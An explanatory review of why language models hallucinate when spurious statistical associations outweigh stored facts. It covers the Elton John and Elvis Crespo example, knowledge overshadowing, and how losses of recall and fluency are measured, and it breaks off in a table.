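# Reducing Hallucinations by Weakening Spurious Associations: Methods and Their Costs in Recall and Fluency

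## How does a false association make a language model say something untrue?

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Some occur because the training text lacks a fact or gets it wrong. But a model can also answer incorrectly when it has learned the right fact, because part of the question has a stronger statistical association with a different answer. Researchers can try to weaken that association by changing the training text, training the model further, or intervening while it generates text. However, the associations that lead to false answers often lead to true ones too, so weakening them may also make the model recall fewer facts or write less fluently.

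### How a model writes

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one, so a model may handle "Elton" as "El" followed by "ton". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the text "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33, and "your" and "that" have less. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be the most likely token, and once "Charles" is added, "Darwin" should be. Unless engineers have connected the model to a search tool or some other check, nothing in this process compares the answer with the facts.

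The model computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per token. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio between their probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's is about ten times as probable. Choosing a token based on these probabilities is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.10 comes up about one time in ten.

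A language model's scores come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, an algorithm has the model predict each next token in a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn this way. From a sentence naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it can learn a fact about Virginia Woolf. From a

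 description of a room that "wasn't just big it was enormous", it can learn that "enormous" is stronger than "big". From text in which professors are always "he", it may learn to associate professors with men. The same procedure produces all of these results, and it rewards truth only as far as truth helps prediction.

### Errors against the world and errors against a source

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over the years, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In machine translation around 2019, it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything the original document did not support, even if it was true. With general-purpose chatbots, it also came to cover false statements about the world. Today it usually means fluent output that is false or that conflicts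 with the prompt or a source supplied with it.

A model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong about the world, since Jon Fosse won it. A summary that says a company beat analysts' expectations, when the article reported that it missed them, is wrong about its source. These two standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked for his address, the model answers that he is fictional and has none, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. They propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state what counts as the truth and which source takes priority in a conflict.

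Researchers define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, separates output that conflicts with the input from output that conflicts with the training data, and treats factual accuracy as a different matter. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is not hallucinating, even though its answer is false. So a claim that a method cuts hallucinations by 40% means little unless readers know which errors were counted.

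### Associations and how they add up

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, start from the limit on how much text a model can memorise. Olmo-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, learned from roughly three trillion tokens. It cannot store all of that text word for word, and most long sequences appear only once, so its predictions have to rely on partial patterns, which Sun and colleagues call subsequences. A subsequence is whatever remains of a text after deleting some tokens and keeping the rest in order. For example, "Singer", "New", "York" and "El" form a subsequence of a sentence even if a dozen other words separate them.

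An association measures how much such a trigger raises the probability of some output:

association = log [ P(output given the trigger) / P(output) ]

The denominator is the output's base rate, meaning its probability across all the prompts people send. The numerator is its probability across only the prompts containing the trigger. A value of zero means the trigger makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a value of ln 10 (about 2.3) means the trigger makes the output ten times as likely. Linguists have used the same quantity for pairs of words since 1990, calling it pointwise mutual information. Nobody can compute it exactly for a chatbot because that would require every possible prompt, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from samples.

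If the triggers act independently, their effects multiply, and the logarithms add:

log P(output given the prompt) = log P(output) + the sum of the associations of all subsequences in the prompt

Independence here means that the presence of one subsequence carries no information about the presence of another, both in general and among the cases where the output appears. Real text constantly breaks both conditions. "York" follows "New" far more often than chance would predict, and a prompt that contains the subsequence "New York" necessarily contains "New". Adding up the contributions of such subsequences counts the same evidence several times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an output has a base rate of 0.001 and that "Lion" and "King" each make it 100 times as likely, mostly because they occur together. The formula gives 0.001 × 100 × 100, an impossible probability of 10. Sun and colleagues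 offer this part of their work as intuition rather than rigorous proof, and the sum is best used to see which output the associations favor.

The paper also proves that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can work roughly like this. In the construction, one component detects the first half of a subsequence earlier in the text, another copies the second half from the current position, and a unit switches on only if both are present. Further layers join the halves into longer patterns, and the last layer adds each pattern's contribution to the logits. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Keeping the patterns apart inside the network also doesn't make the words in the text independent of one another.

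Direct inspection of trained models gives the additive picture better support. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, respond to the subject and raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others respond to "country of" and raise the logits of Italy, Spain and many other countries, whatever the subject is. Italy ends up with the highest logit because both groups raise it. The heads that respond to the subject do much the same whatever the question. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from, one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". The paper used only prompts where the right answer ranked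 among the model's top ten, so raising these irrelevant logits is part of ordinary successful recall.

### Elton John and Elvis Crespo

Sun and colleagues give the example of a prompt that describes a successful singer born in New York and breaks off at "El". Elvis Crespo fits the description, but Olmo-7B tends to produce Elton John, who does not, because "successful singer" and "El" together are more strongly associated with his name than the birthplace is with Crespo's. Adding that the singer has never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John even more likely. If anything, it should make him less likely, since he composed songs for the film. The model associates the film's title with him, and the word "never" does little to cancel that association.

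Suppose, using invented numbers, that both names have a base rate of 0.001 and that one trigger matters for each. The trigger for Elton John has an association of ln 100, and the one for Elvis Crespo has an association of ln 20. Elton John's log-probability is then ln 0.001 + ln 100, or −6.9 + 4.6 = −2.3, which is a probability of 0.10. The same calculation gives Crespo a probability of 0.02. If no other name exceeds 0.10, greedy decoding yields Elton John every time, and sampling yields him five times as often as Crespo.

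There are two ways to reverse this. Weakening the false tie tenfold, from ln 100 to ln 10, lowers Elton John to 0.01, below Crespo's 0.02. Strengthening the faithful tie tenfold, from ln 20 to ln 200, raises Crespo to 0.20, above Elton John's 0.10. Any factor greater than five would reverse the order in either case. Weakening the false tie leaves the right answer at 0.02, however, so a third name with 0.03 would now win. In a real model the probabilities must sum to one, so the probability Elton John loses goes to other answers, but not necessarily to Crespo. Strengthening the faithful tie raises the right answer, but the wrong one stays at 0.10 and still turns up under sampling, half as often as the right one.

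*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approach to describe a similar competition between cues. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because training text associates short distances with walking, and this association outweighs the need to bring the car. In the paper's mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often each cue appeared with its kind of task in pretraining, and on how strongly each cue is tied to its answer.

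This explanation makes the strong assumption that once both cues are in the prompt, the rest of the prompt doesn't affect which one the model favors. That comes close to assuming the error it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in the training text. They accept that where the cues often appeared together, a model may have learned which one matters and may avoid the mistake. Their results fit a tendency better than a strict rule. On 500 everyday choices of this sort, with web search off, Gemini was wrong on 3.6%, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

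### Confident errors and near-random ones

When one false association is much stronger than the competing ones, the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer with high probability. Sun and colleagues place several known failures in this category, including knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. In other cases no association dominates, usually because nothing in the prompt is strongly associated with any answer, right or wrong, as with a question about an obscure person's relatives. Probability is then spread over many candidates, and the model picks among them almost at random.

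*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares this second kind of error to a student guessing on a hard exam. If training gives a model no way to tell true statements from plausible false ones, it will produce some false ones, and most tests then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Weakening associations doesn't help here because no dominant association causes the error. The model needs either the missing fact or a reason to decline the question.

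Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 12,293 factual prompts, of which it got 3,506 right. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities moved. A large shift meant that the answer had depended on something the model had learned about that subject. This was true of 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, so about one error in six came from a strong association. The cutoff was strict, since the shift had to exceed the average for correct answers, and a looser one would have raised the share.

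Errors were more likely to involve a strong tie when the subject was well known. Among the least-known subjects, 1% of all answers were errors with a strong tie and 94% were errors without one. Among the best-known, the figures were 14% and 34%, and 52% of the answers were correct. People mostly ask about well-known things, so the share of association-driven errors in daily use may well be higher than one in six. However, these figures come from sentence completions by a fairly small model, and larger models know more of the obscure facts.

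Inside the model, the confident errors also resemble correct answers. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps the model answer questions about his career but makes it more likely to get his birthplace, Honolulu, wrong. Cheang and colleagues' example of a true completion is that he studied in Chicago. He actually taught law there, so their example shows how easily the association misleads.

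### Why common patterns get the stronger training signal

Training favours frequent patterns from the start. At each step the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that would improve the predictions. For a simplified kind of transformer, Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on the part of the gradient that belongs to one trigger and one following token. Leaving aside a factor for the size of the network's parameters, the limit is proportional to

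(share of training examples containing the trigger) × (gap between the model's average prediction and the true rate at which the token follows)

If one trigger occurs in one example in a thousand, another occurs in one in a million, and the model is equally wrong about both, the upper limit on the gradient is a thousand times lower for the rare trigger. The common trigger's association can grow quickly, while the rare one's, which may be the one that leads to the right answer, gets only small corrections. The common association's gradient shrinks once the model predicts the common pattern well, but by then that association is already much stronger.

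How much more slowly a model learns rare associations than common ones depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case in which each step of plain gradient descent, with a step size of one, multiplies the remaining error for an item by one minus the item's frequency. After 100 steps, an item with a frequency of 0.1 has almost no error left, while one with a frequency of 0.0001 still has 99% of it. Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a measure of its size, which largely cancels the effect of frequency. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with each optimizer, plain gradient descent made almost no progress on rare words, while Adam improved on common and rare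 words alike. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, learns rare associations better than Adam does.

The gradient argument is therefore weaker for real models than the simplified formula suggests, though Kunstner and colleagues varied how rare the predicted words were and did not study rare triggers. Better optimizers help the faithful association grow, but they do not remove the spurious one, because it is real in the data. A large share of the text about successful singers whose names begin with "El" is about Elton John, and a model that learned the statistics perfectly would learn this too.

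### Why weakening a tie has a price

The association between *The Lion King* and Elton John is useful when the model is asked who composed the film's songs. In the invented numbers, the film's title makes "Elton John" 100 times as likely, and the words about composing songs make it another five times as likely, which raises its probability from a base rate of 0.001 to 0.5. Weakening the title's association tenfold, to help the model answer "Elvis Crespo" to the earlier question, would reduce the probability of the right answer here to 0.05. A remedy that acted only when the prompt mentions a New York birthplace would avoid this loss, but it would first have to recognise such cases. Strengthening the faithful association between New York and Elvis Crespo could also cause errors, because a very strong association would make the model name him in place of other singers from the city.

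Associations can also help when a model has no stored fact to use. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of inferring from an Italian name that a person was born in Rome, which happens to be right for Enrico Fermi. If a person never appeared in the training text, the name may be the only evidence, and guessing from it is better than guessing with no evidence. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) finds that models tend to learn which words occur together instead of the underlying fact, and that this also helps on straightforward questions but works badly when the models have to reason with the fact.

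*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a learner much simpler than a language model. The learner is trained on points on a sphere with yes-or-no labels, and in some regions a point's position predicts its label well. Any version of the learner that does well on new points has to use that correlation, so it makes confident mistakes on the exceptions. If it is tuned to memorise each training example separately, it becomes easy to tell what it has learned from what it has not, but it can predict almost nothing about new points. Transformers are far more complicated, and the theorem does not show that every correction must reduce generalisation this much. It does give a reason to doubt that one could remove all the correlations and keep the ability to generalise.

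Fluency depends on the same kind of learning. The association that makes "enormous" follow naturally from "wasn't just big" has nothing to do with facts, and idioms, grammar and set phrases all depend on similar associations. Many of these are stronger than the ones that cause false answers, so a method that simply penalised strong associations would weaken the link between "New" and "York" long before it affected the Elton John example.

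## What shows that associations cause errors, rather than missing knowledge?

A wrong answer alone does not show why the model gave it. A model that names Elton John instead of Elvis Crespo may have learned that Crespo was born in New York but still produced the more strongly associated name, or it may never have learned anything about Crespo. Weakening an association can bring out the right answer only if the model has stored it. To separate the two cases, researchers change the prompt around a suspected trigger, change how often facts appear in the training text, or ask the model separately for the fact it failed to use.

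### Tracing an error to its trigger

Sun and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the subsequence of a prompt most strongly associated with a particular false output. Estimating an association takes many prompts, so the program makes 512 variants by replacing random tokens with others that the model represents by similar numbers. For example, "born" may become "died" or "founded", and "Raymond" may become "Robert". Earlier methods often used a second language model to fill in blanked-out tokens, but such a model tends to repeat the same few completions, which makes the variants too similar.

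A prompt of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsequences, too many to test, so the program uses a beam search. It scores each token alone as a trigger and keeps the 20 best. It then adds one more token from the prompt to each, scores the results and again keeps the 20 best, repeating this step until longer triggers stop scoring higher. This search can miss a trigger whose parts have little effect on their own.

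A real trigger should bring back the same false output in unrelated text. To check this, Sun and colleagues kept the trigger as half of the prompt and filled the rest in four ways: with random tokens, with the older language model BERT, with GPT-4o mini, and by asking ChatGPT to write new sentences around the trigger. The prompts came from areas such as code, biographies and scientific references, where a program can check the answers. On Llama-70B, the triggers reproduced the error 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for tokens chosen by the best established method, which selects them by the attention the model gives them. On Olmo-7B, the triggers reproduced it 42.5% of the time. The best established method there was a different one, which estimates how much each token contributed to the output, and its tokens reproduced the error 27.5% of the time. Even when the trigger made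 up only a quarter of the prompt and the rest was random tokens, both models repeated the error more than 20% of the time.

Sun and colleagues changed the prompts, so their results are causal evidence that a few tokens are often enough to produce the error. The comparison with other methods is less clear. The established methods were designed to explain one prediction in one prompt, so a test on new prompts favors the new method. The score is also not adjusted for how often the model gives an output anyway, so a common output will score well with almost any trigger. That probably happened with numerical questions, where every method scored above 50% on both models. It is less likely to explain the results for biographies, where the new method scored 29% on Llama-70B and the best of the others scored 4.9%.

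In one of their examples, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper at a given address on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. It instead described the paper that introduced the Adam optimizer, which has a different address. The search identified pieces of the given address as the trigger, including digits that date the requested paper to October 2014. The Adam paper is one of the best-known from that period. When Sun and colleagues placed similar addresses among random characters, or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o named the Adam paper again.

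The trigger is clear in this case, but missing knowledge may also have contributed to the error. GPT-4o can't infer a paper's subject from the number in such an address, and it may never have learned which paper has this number. If so, weakening the association with Adam would only lead it to give another wrong title.

Sun and colleagues also looked for the source of these associations in Dolma, the public collection of text used to train Olmo-7B. Among the documents that contained a trigger, they measured the share that also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error, so it accounts for about half of the variation. The result fits the idea that models learn these associations from words appearing together, but it is only a correlation. Proving that idea would require retraining Olmo on altered text.

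### Changing how often facts appear in training

Researchers have run experiments of that kind on a smaller scale. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes further training of existing models on text about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each person always had 40 sentences, and each run started from the same saved model. The runs differed only in how often each person appeared alongside a particular institution. The researchers then gave the model a description that mentioned an award and a society shared by both people in a pair, plus one institution, and measured which person it preferred. Changing the training frequencies changed the preference. Wang and colleagues likewise induced hallucinations by linking certain surnames to personal attributes in synthetic training text.

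*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure this effect. It studies pairs of facts that share most of their wording. "Happy New" should be followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" by "Day", but a model trained on many more examples of the first may complete both with "Year". In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

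They measure overshadowing by the relative hallucination rate:

relative hallucination rate = P(common answer given the rare prompt) / P(common answer given the common prompt)

If a model answers "Year" to 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones, its relative hallucination rate is 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5. A rate of 1 means the model gives the common answer equally often to both kinds of prompt, despite the words that distinguish them. Dividing by the rate on common prompts adjusts for models that have not learned the common fact well either.

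Zhang and colleagues varied three things:

- Relative popularity is the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. Five statements that lead to "Dubai" for every one that leads to "Istanbul" give a value of 5.
- Relative length is the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number that distinguish it from the common prompt. If only "singer" does so in a prompt of seven tokens, the value is 7.
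- Model size is the number of parameters, which ranged from 160 million to 13 billion.

They trained models on statements made of random tokens, so that nothing in ordinary language could affect the results and the training text contained no false statements. They changed one variable at a time. In each case the relative hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable. For relative popularity, P, the formula is

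relative hallucination rate = α log(P / P₀)

where α is the slope and P₀ is the popularity at which the fitted line reaches zero. The formulas for length and size have the same form. Going from 2 to 4 therefore adds as much to the rate as going from 50 to 100. A line like this cannot hold indefinitely, since the rate levels off once the model gives the common answer to nearly every rare prompt.

To test whether the law applies beyond random tokens, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English about times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic and logic. They then predicted the hallucination rates using the lines fitted on random tokens. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 50% would be 46% or 54%. This is good for a simple formula, but the fine-tuning data had the same structure as the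 random statements, with one common answer competing against one rare one at a known ratio. Nobody can count real facts this precisely, because text expresses the same fact in countless ways, and Zhang and colleagues leave that problem open.

Earlier results also suggest that the straight line is only approximate. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on questions about when events happened. The hallucination rate rose by 8.4 percentage points when the ratio of common to rare facts doubled from 25 to 50, and by 11.7 points when the ratio doubled again to 100. A logarithmic law would give the same increase for both doublings.

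These experiments are strong evidence that an imbalance in the training text causes errors, even when all the text is true, but weaker evidence that the model has stored the right answer. A model that outputs "Happy Groundhog Year" may have learned "Day" and suppressed it, or it may have learned only that "Year" usually follows "Happy". Zhang and colleagues' decoding method, CoDA, recovers some rare answers without further training, so the models must have stored at least part of the information needed for those answers.

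Spurious associations and missing knowledge are even harder to tell apart in trained models. When Zhang and colleagues asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. The model did name Fei-Fei Li, so it knew of at least one woman in the field, but it may not have known enough others to fill a list.

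### Do larger models overshadow more?

According to the law, larger models are more prone to overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and merge rare facts into common patterns. If this applied to hallucinations in general, larger models would be less reliable.

The 2024 experiments support the trend only loosely. Zhang and colleagues used random-token statements to test five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. Averaged over four levels of imbalance, the hallucination rate was 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At the most extreme imbalance, the smallest model had the higher rate, 95.8% compared with 92.7% for the largest. The differences between Pythia and Llama-2-7B were often much larger, but those models also differ in design and in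 the text used to pretrain them.

The hallucination rate also depends on the stage of training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of Pythia from scratch on random-token statements and measured the relative hallucination rate after every pass through the data. The rate climbed to nearly 100%, then fell as the models learned the rare facts. In larger models the rise came earlier, but the peak was shorter and the fall faster. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that once the model has learned the common statements, the rare ones account for more of the remaining error and receive more of the corrections.

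Larger models could therefore look worse in a comparison made early in training and better in one made later. It is unclear which stage best represents a commercial model. Pretraining usually covers most of its text only a few times, whereas these experiments repeated the same statements many times. Huang and colleagues also found that a larger dataset delayed the recovery, because the model had more rare facts to learn.

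Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a clear benefit from size on a different task. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references followed the formula

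quality = σ(α log₁₀(model size) + β log₁₀(works on the topic) + γ)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so making a model ten times larger multiplies quality / (1 − quality) by about 4.4, while having ten times as many works on the topic multiplies it by about 1.6. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

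Smith and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. Training data tends to improve along with model size from one generation to the next, and the number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to how often the topic appeared in training. They say a controlled experiment would have to vary training frequency separately from model size.

Their result does not directly contradict the overshadowing law, because the two measure different things. Smith and colleagues measure how accurate a model's references are. The relative hallucination rate measures how often a rare prompt leads to one particular wrong answer, and it does not count right answers at all. Both can rise together, as these invented figures show:

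| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare prompt: right answer | 10% | 25% |
| Rare prompt: common answer, which is wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Rare prompt: some other wrong answer | 60% | 15% |
| Common prompt: right answer | 60% | 95% |
| Relative hallucination rate | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The large model answers more of the rare prompts correctly, but its relative hallucination rate is higher. It makes fewer scattered errors, and in a larger share of its remaining errors it gives the common answer to a prompt that needs a different one.

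The proposed explanations do conflict. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate internal dimensions, so the facts interfere with one another and rare ones get lost. A larger model has more dimensions, so the facts interfere less. Some of the smallest models they tested also behaved much as overshadowing would predict. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics.

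The evidence so far suggests that making models larger will not by itself remove overshadowing, because a larger model can learn the common pattern faster and may apply it too widely until it has also learned the exceptions. The evidence does not show that larger models hallucinate more overall.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested more directly whether models have stored the facts they get wrong. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the answer appeared and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on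 either task.

Calderon and colleagues used four questions to test whether the model could recall the fact without that help. For two of them, the model had to name the item that came second in the article, such as the place where Oasis first played. For the other two, it had to name the item that came first, such as the band that first played at the Boardwalk. Each pair contained one question close to the article's wording and one in more natural language. The model had to answer all four correctly more than half of the time. They ran these tests on 13 models, with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

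The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Even with thinking, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors came from stored facts it could not recall, and the share was larger for stronger models. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their errors came from facts they had stored but could not recall.

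Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts, even though it had stored most of them. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Questions that worked backwards were also harder, but not when the model could choose from a list of answers.

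The definitions make the gap between stored and known facts look larger than it might otherwise be. A model counted as having stored a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks, with about 100 words of helpful context, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly. Some of the contexts may also have made the answer easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts. However, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the strongest models could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored, which is consistent with the test detecting whether facts were stored.

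A model may fail to recall a fact because the question is too weakly associated with the answer, so the failure alone does not show that another association suppressed the fact. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing for suppression. They wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that broadly fit two similar people, then adding one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. They also asked it separately about the decisive fact for each scientist.

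Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Depending on the model and its settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it made an error. Missing knowledge still mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking chose wrongly on 19% of the questions when it knew both facts and on 40% when it did not. When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate fell to at most 3.4%, and there were no errors in six of the eight model settings.

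Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as measured by the views, length and links of their Wikipedia page, so the results do not support the explanation that models choose the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from associations with particular details, such as an award or an institution. This is consistent with the overshadowing law, in which popularity means how often an answer occurs with certain words rather than fame. However, they could not see the training text or the inside of the models, so they have evidence that the models failed to use facts they had, but not of what caused the failure.

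### Which errors could weakening an association repair?

Weakening an association is most useful when the model has stored the right answer and one wrong answer dominates. In other cases it does less, or nothing:

| | One wrong association dominates | No association dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The model has stored the right fact | Weakening it can bring out the right answer | Weakening has no clear target; thinking or a more helpful prompt may work |
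| The model has not stored the right fact | Weakening it removes one wrong answer, but another may replace it | The model needs the fact, or a reason to decline |

We don't know how many errors belong in the top left cell, because each of these studies measured only part of what it requires. Cheang and colleagues traced about one in six errors on LLaMA-3-8B and one in seven on Mistral-7B to a strong association, but did not check whether the models had also stored the right answers. Calderon and colleagues checked for stored answers, but not for a dominant wrong answer. Hu and colleagues checked that the models knew the decisive facts, but could not identify the association behind each error. They also wrote their questions to make two similar people compete, so the errors they found are probably more common in their tests than in ordinary use.

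Even in the favorable case, weakening the association is not the only option. Errors nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues supplied the scientists' profiles, which suggests that strengthening the path to the right answer can work very well. Weakening the association can also interfere with correct answers. Cheang and colleagues disrupted different parts of LLaMA-3-8B and found that the parts that mattered most for errors with a strong association were largely the same ones that mattered for correct recall.

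## How are losses of recall and fluency measured?

Weakening an association can remove true statements along with false ones, but a count of hallucinations measures only the drop in false ones. A model that declined every question would produce no hallucinations, for example, but it would also give no correct answers. Researchers therefore also have to measure how many correct facts the model still states and whether its text still reads well.

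### Precision and recall in long answers

For a long answer, such as a biography, researchers calculate two fractions:

factual precision = correct claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

recall = relevant facts the answer states / all relevant facts

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, of which 14 are correct, and a complete biography would contain 25 facts. If each correct claim states a different one of those facts, precision is 14/20, or 70%, and recall is 14/25, or 56%. An editor then removes the 6 false claims and 6 of the correct ones, leaving 8 correct claims. Precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 8/25, or 32%.

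Researchers often combine the two fractions into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. In the example, F1 falls from 62% to 48%, so the cut made the answer worse by this measure. Removing only the six false claims would have raised it to 72%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but one often matters more than the other. Someone looking up the dose of a drug may prefer the shorter answer, while someone who wants a list of every known side effect may not.

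### Checking an answer claim by claim

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use language models to check answers. One model first breaks the answer into short statements that make sense on their own. The result depends on how finely it splits the answer. "Elvis Crespo was born in New York in 1981" has the right place and the wrong year, so it counts as one false claim if left whole, or as one true claim and one false one if split. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers split the answers in the same way.

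A search program then finds documents on the topic, and a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by them. Only supported claims count towards precision, so a true claim that the documents don't mention lowers the score as much as a false one. "Not supported" was the most common label for every model on every set of questions, and precision on biographies was between 6% and 14%. Many of the unsupported claims may have been true, because the documents yielded an average of 11.4 reference facts per person, while the models made roughly 30 claims.

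The labelling model also makes mistakes. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested models on statements about himself because he knew which were false. The best models identified the known false statements with an F1 of 0.93, but one person's life is a narrow test. Even an accurate labelling model can distort a comparison. If it rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones, measured precision will average 69.5% for the 20-claim biography and 95% for the 8-claim version, a gain of 25.5 points instead of 30.

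### Choosing the facts that should have appeared

Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of what a good answer would contain. Jafari and colleagues describe an earlier shortcut that divides the number of supported claims by a target number of facts, which is based on how many claims a group of models typically makes. The target therefore depends on the models under test, and an answer full of trivia can score as well as one that covers the essentials.

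Jafari and colleagues instead build the list of facts from documents, using Wikipedia for biographies and Google Search for some other topics. A model extracts facts from one passage at a time, and a program groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. Another model then decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact. This list has its own bias, because the first model is instructed to extract specific or unusual facts and discouraged from including general statements. In the example given with those instructions, the source describes Adam Brody as an American actor, but the list omits this, so an answer that included it would get no credit for recall.

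Since some facts matter more than others, a model also rates each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and, in its standard form, adds them to get a weight:

weight = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = total weight of the facts stated / total weight of all the facts

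Suppose 5 of the 25 facts in the biography are essential, with both ratings at 5, and the other 20 are minor, with both ratings at 2. Each essential fact has a weight of 2 and each minor one 0.5, so the weights add up to 20. If the shortened answer keeps all five essential facts and three minor ones, its weighted recall is 11.5/20, or 57.5%. If it keeps eight minor facts and no essential ones, the result is 4/20, or 20%. Plain recall is 32% in both cases.

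Jafari and colleagues tested six models: two versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All are small or old by current standards. In the ranges below, every fact counts equally.

| Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 183 biographies | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
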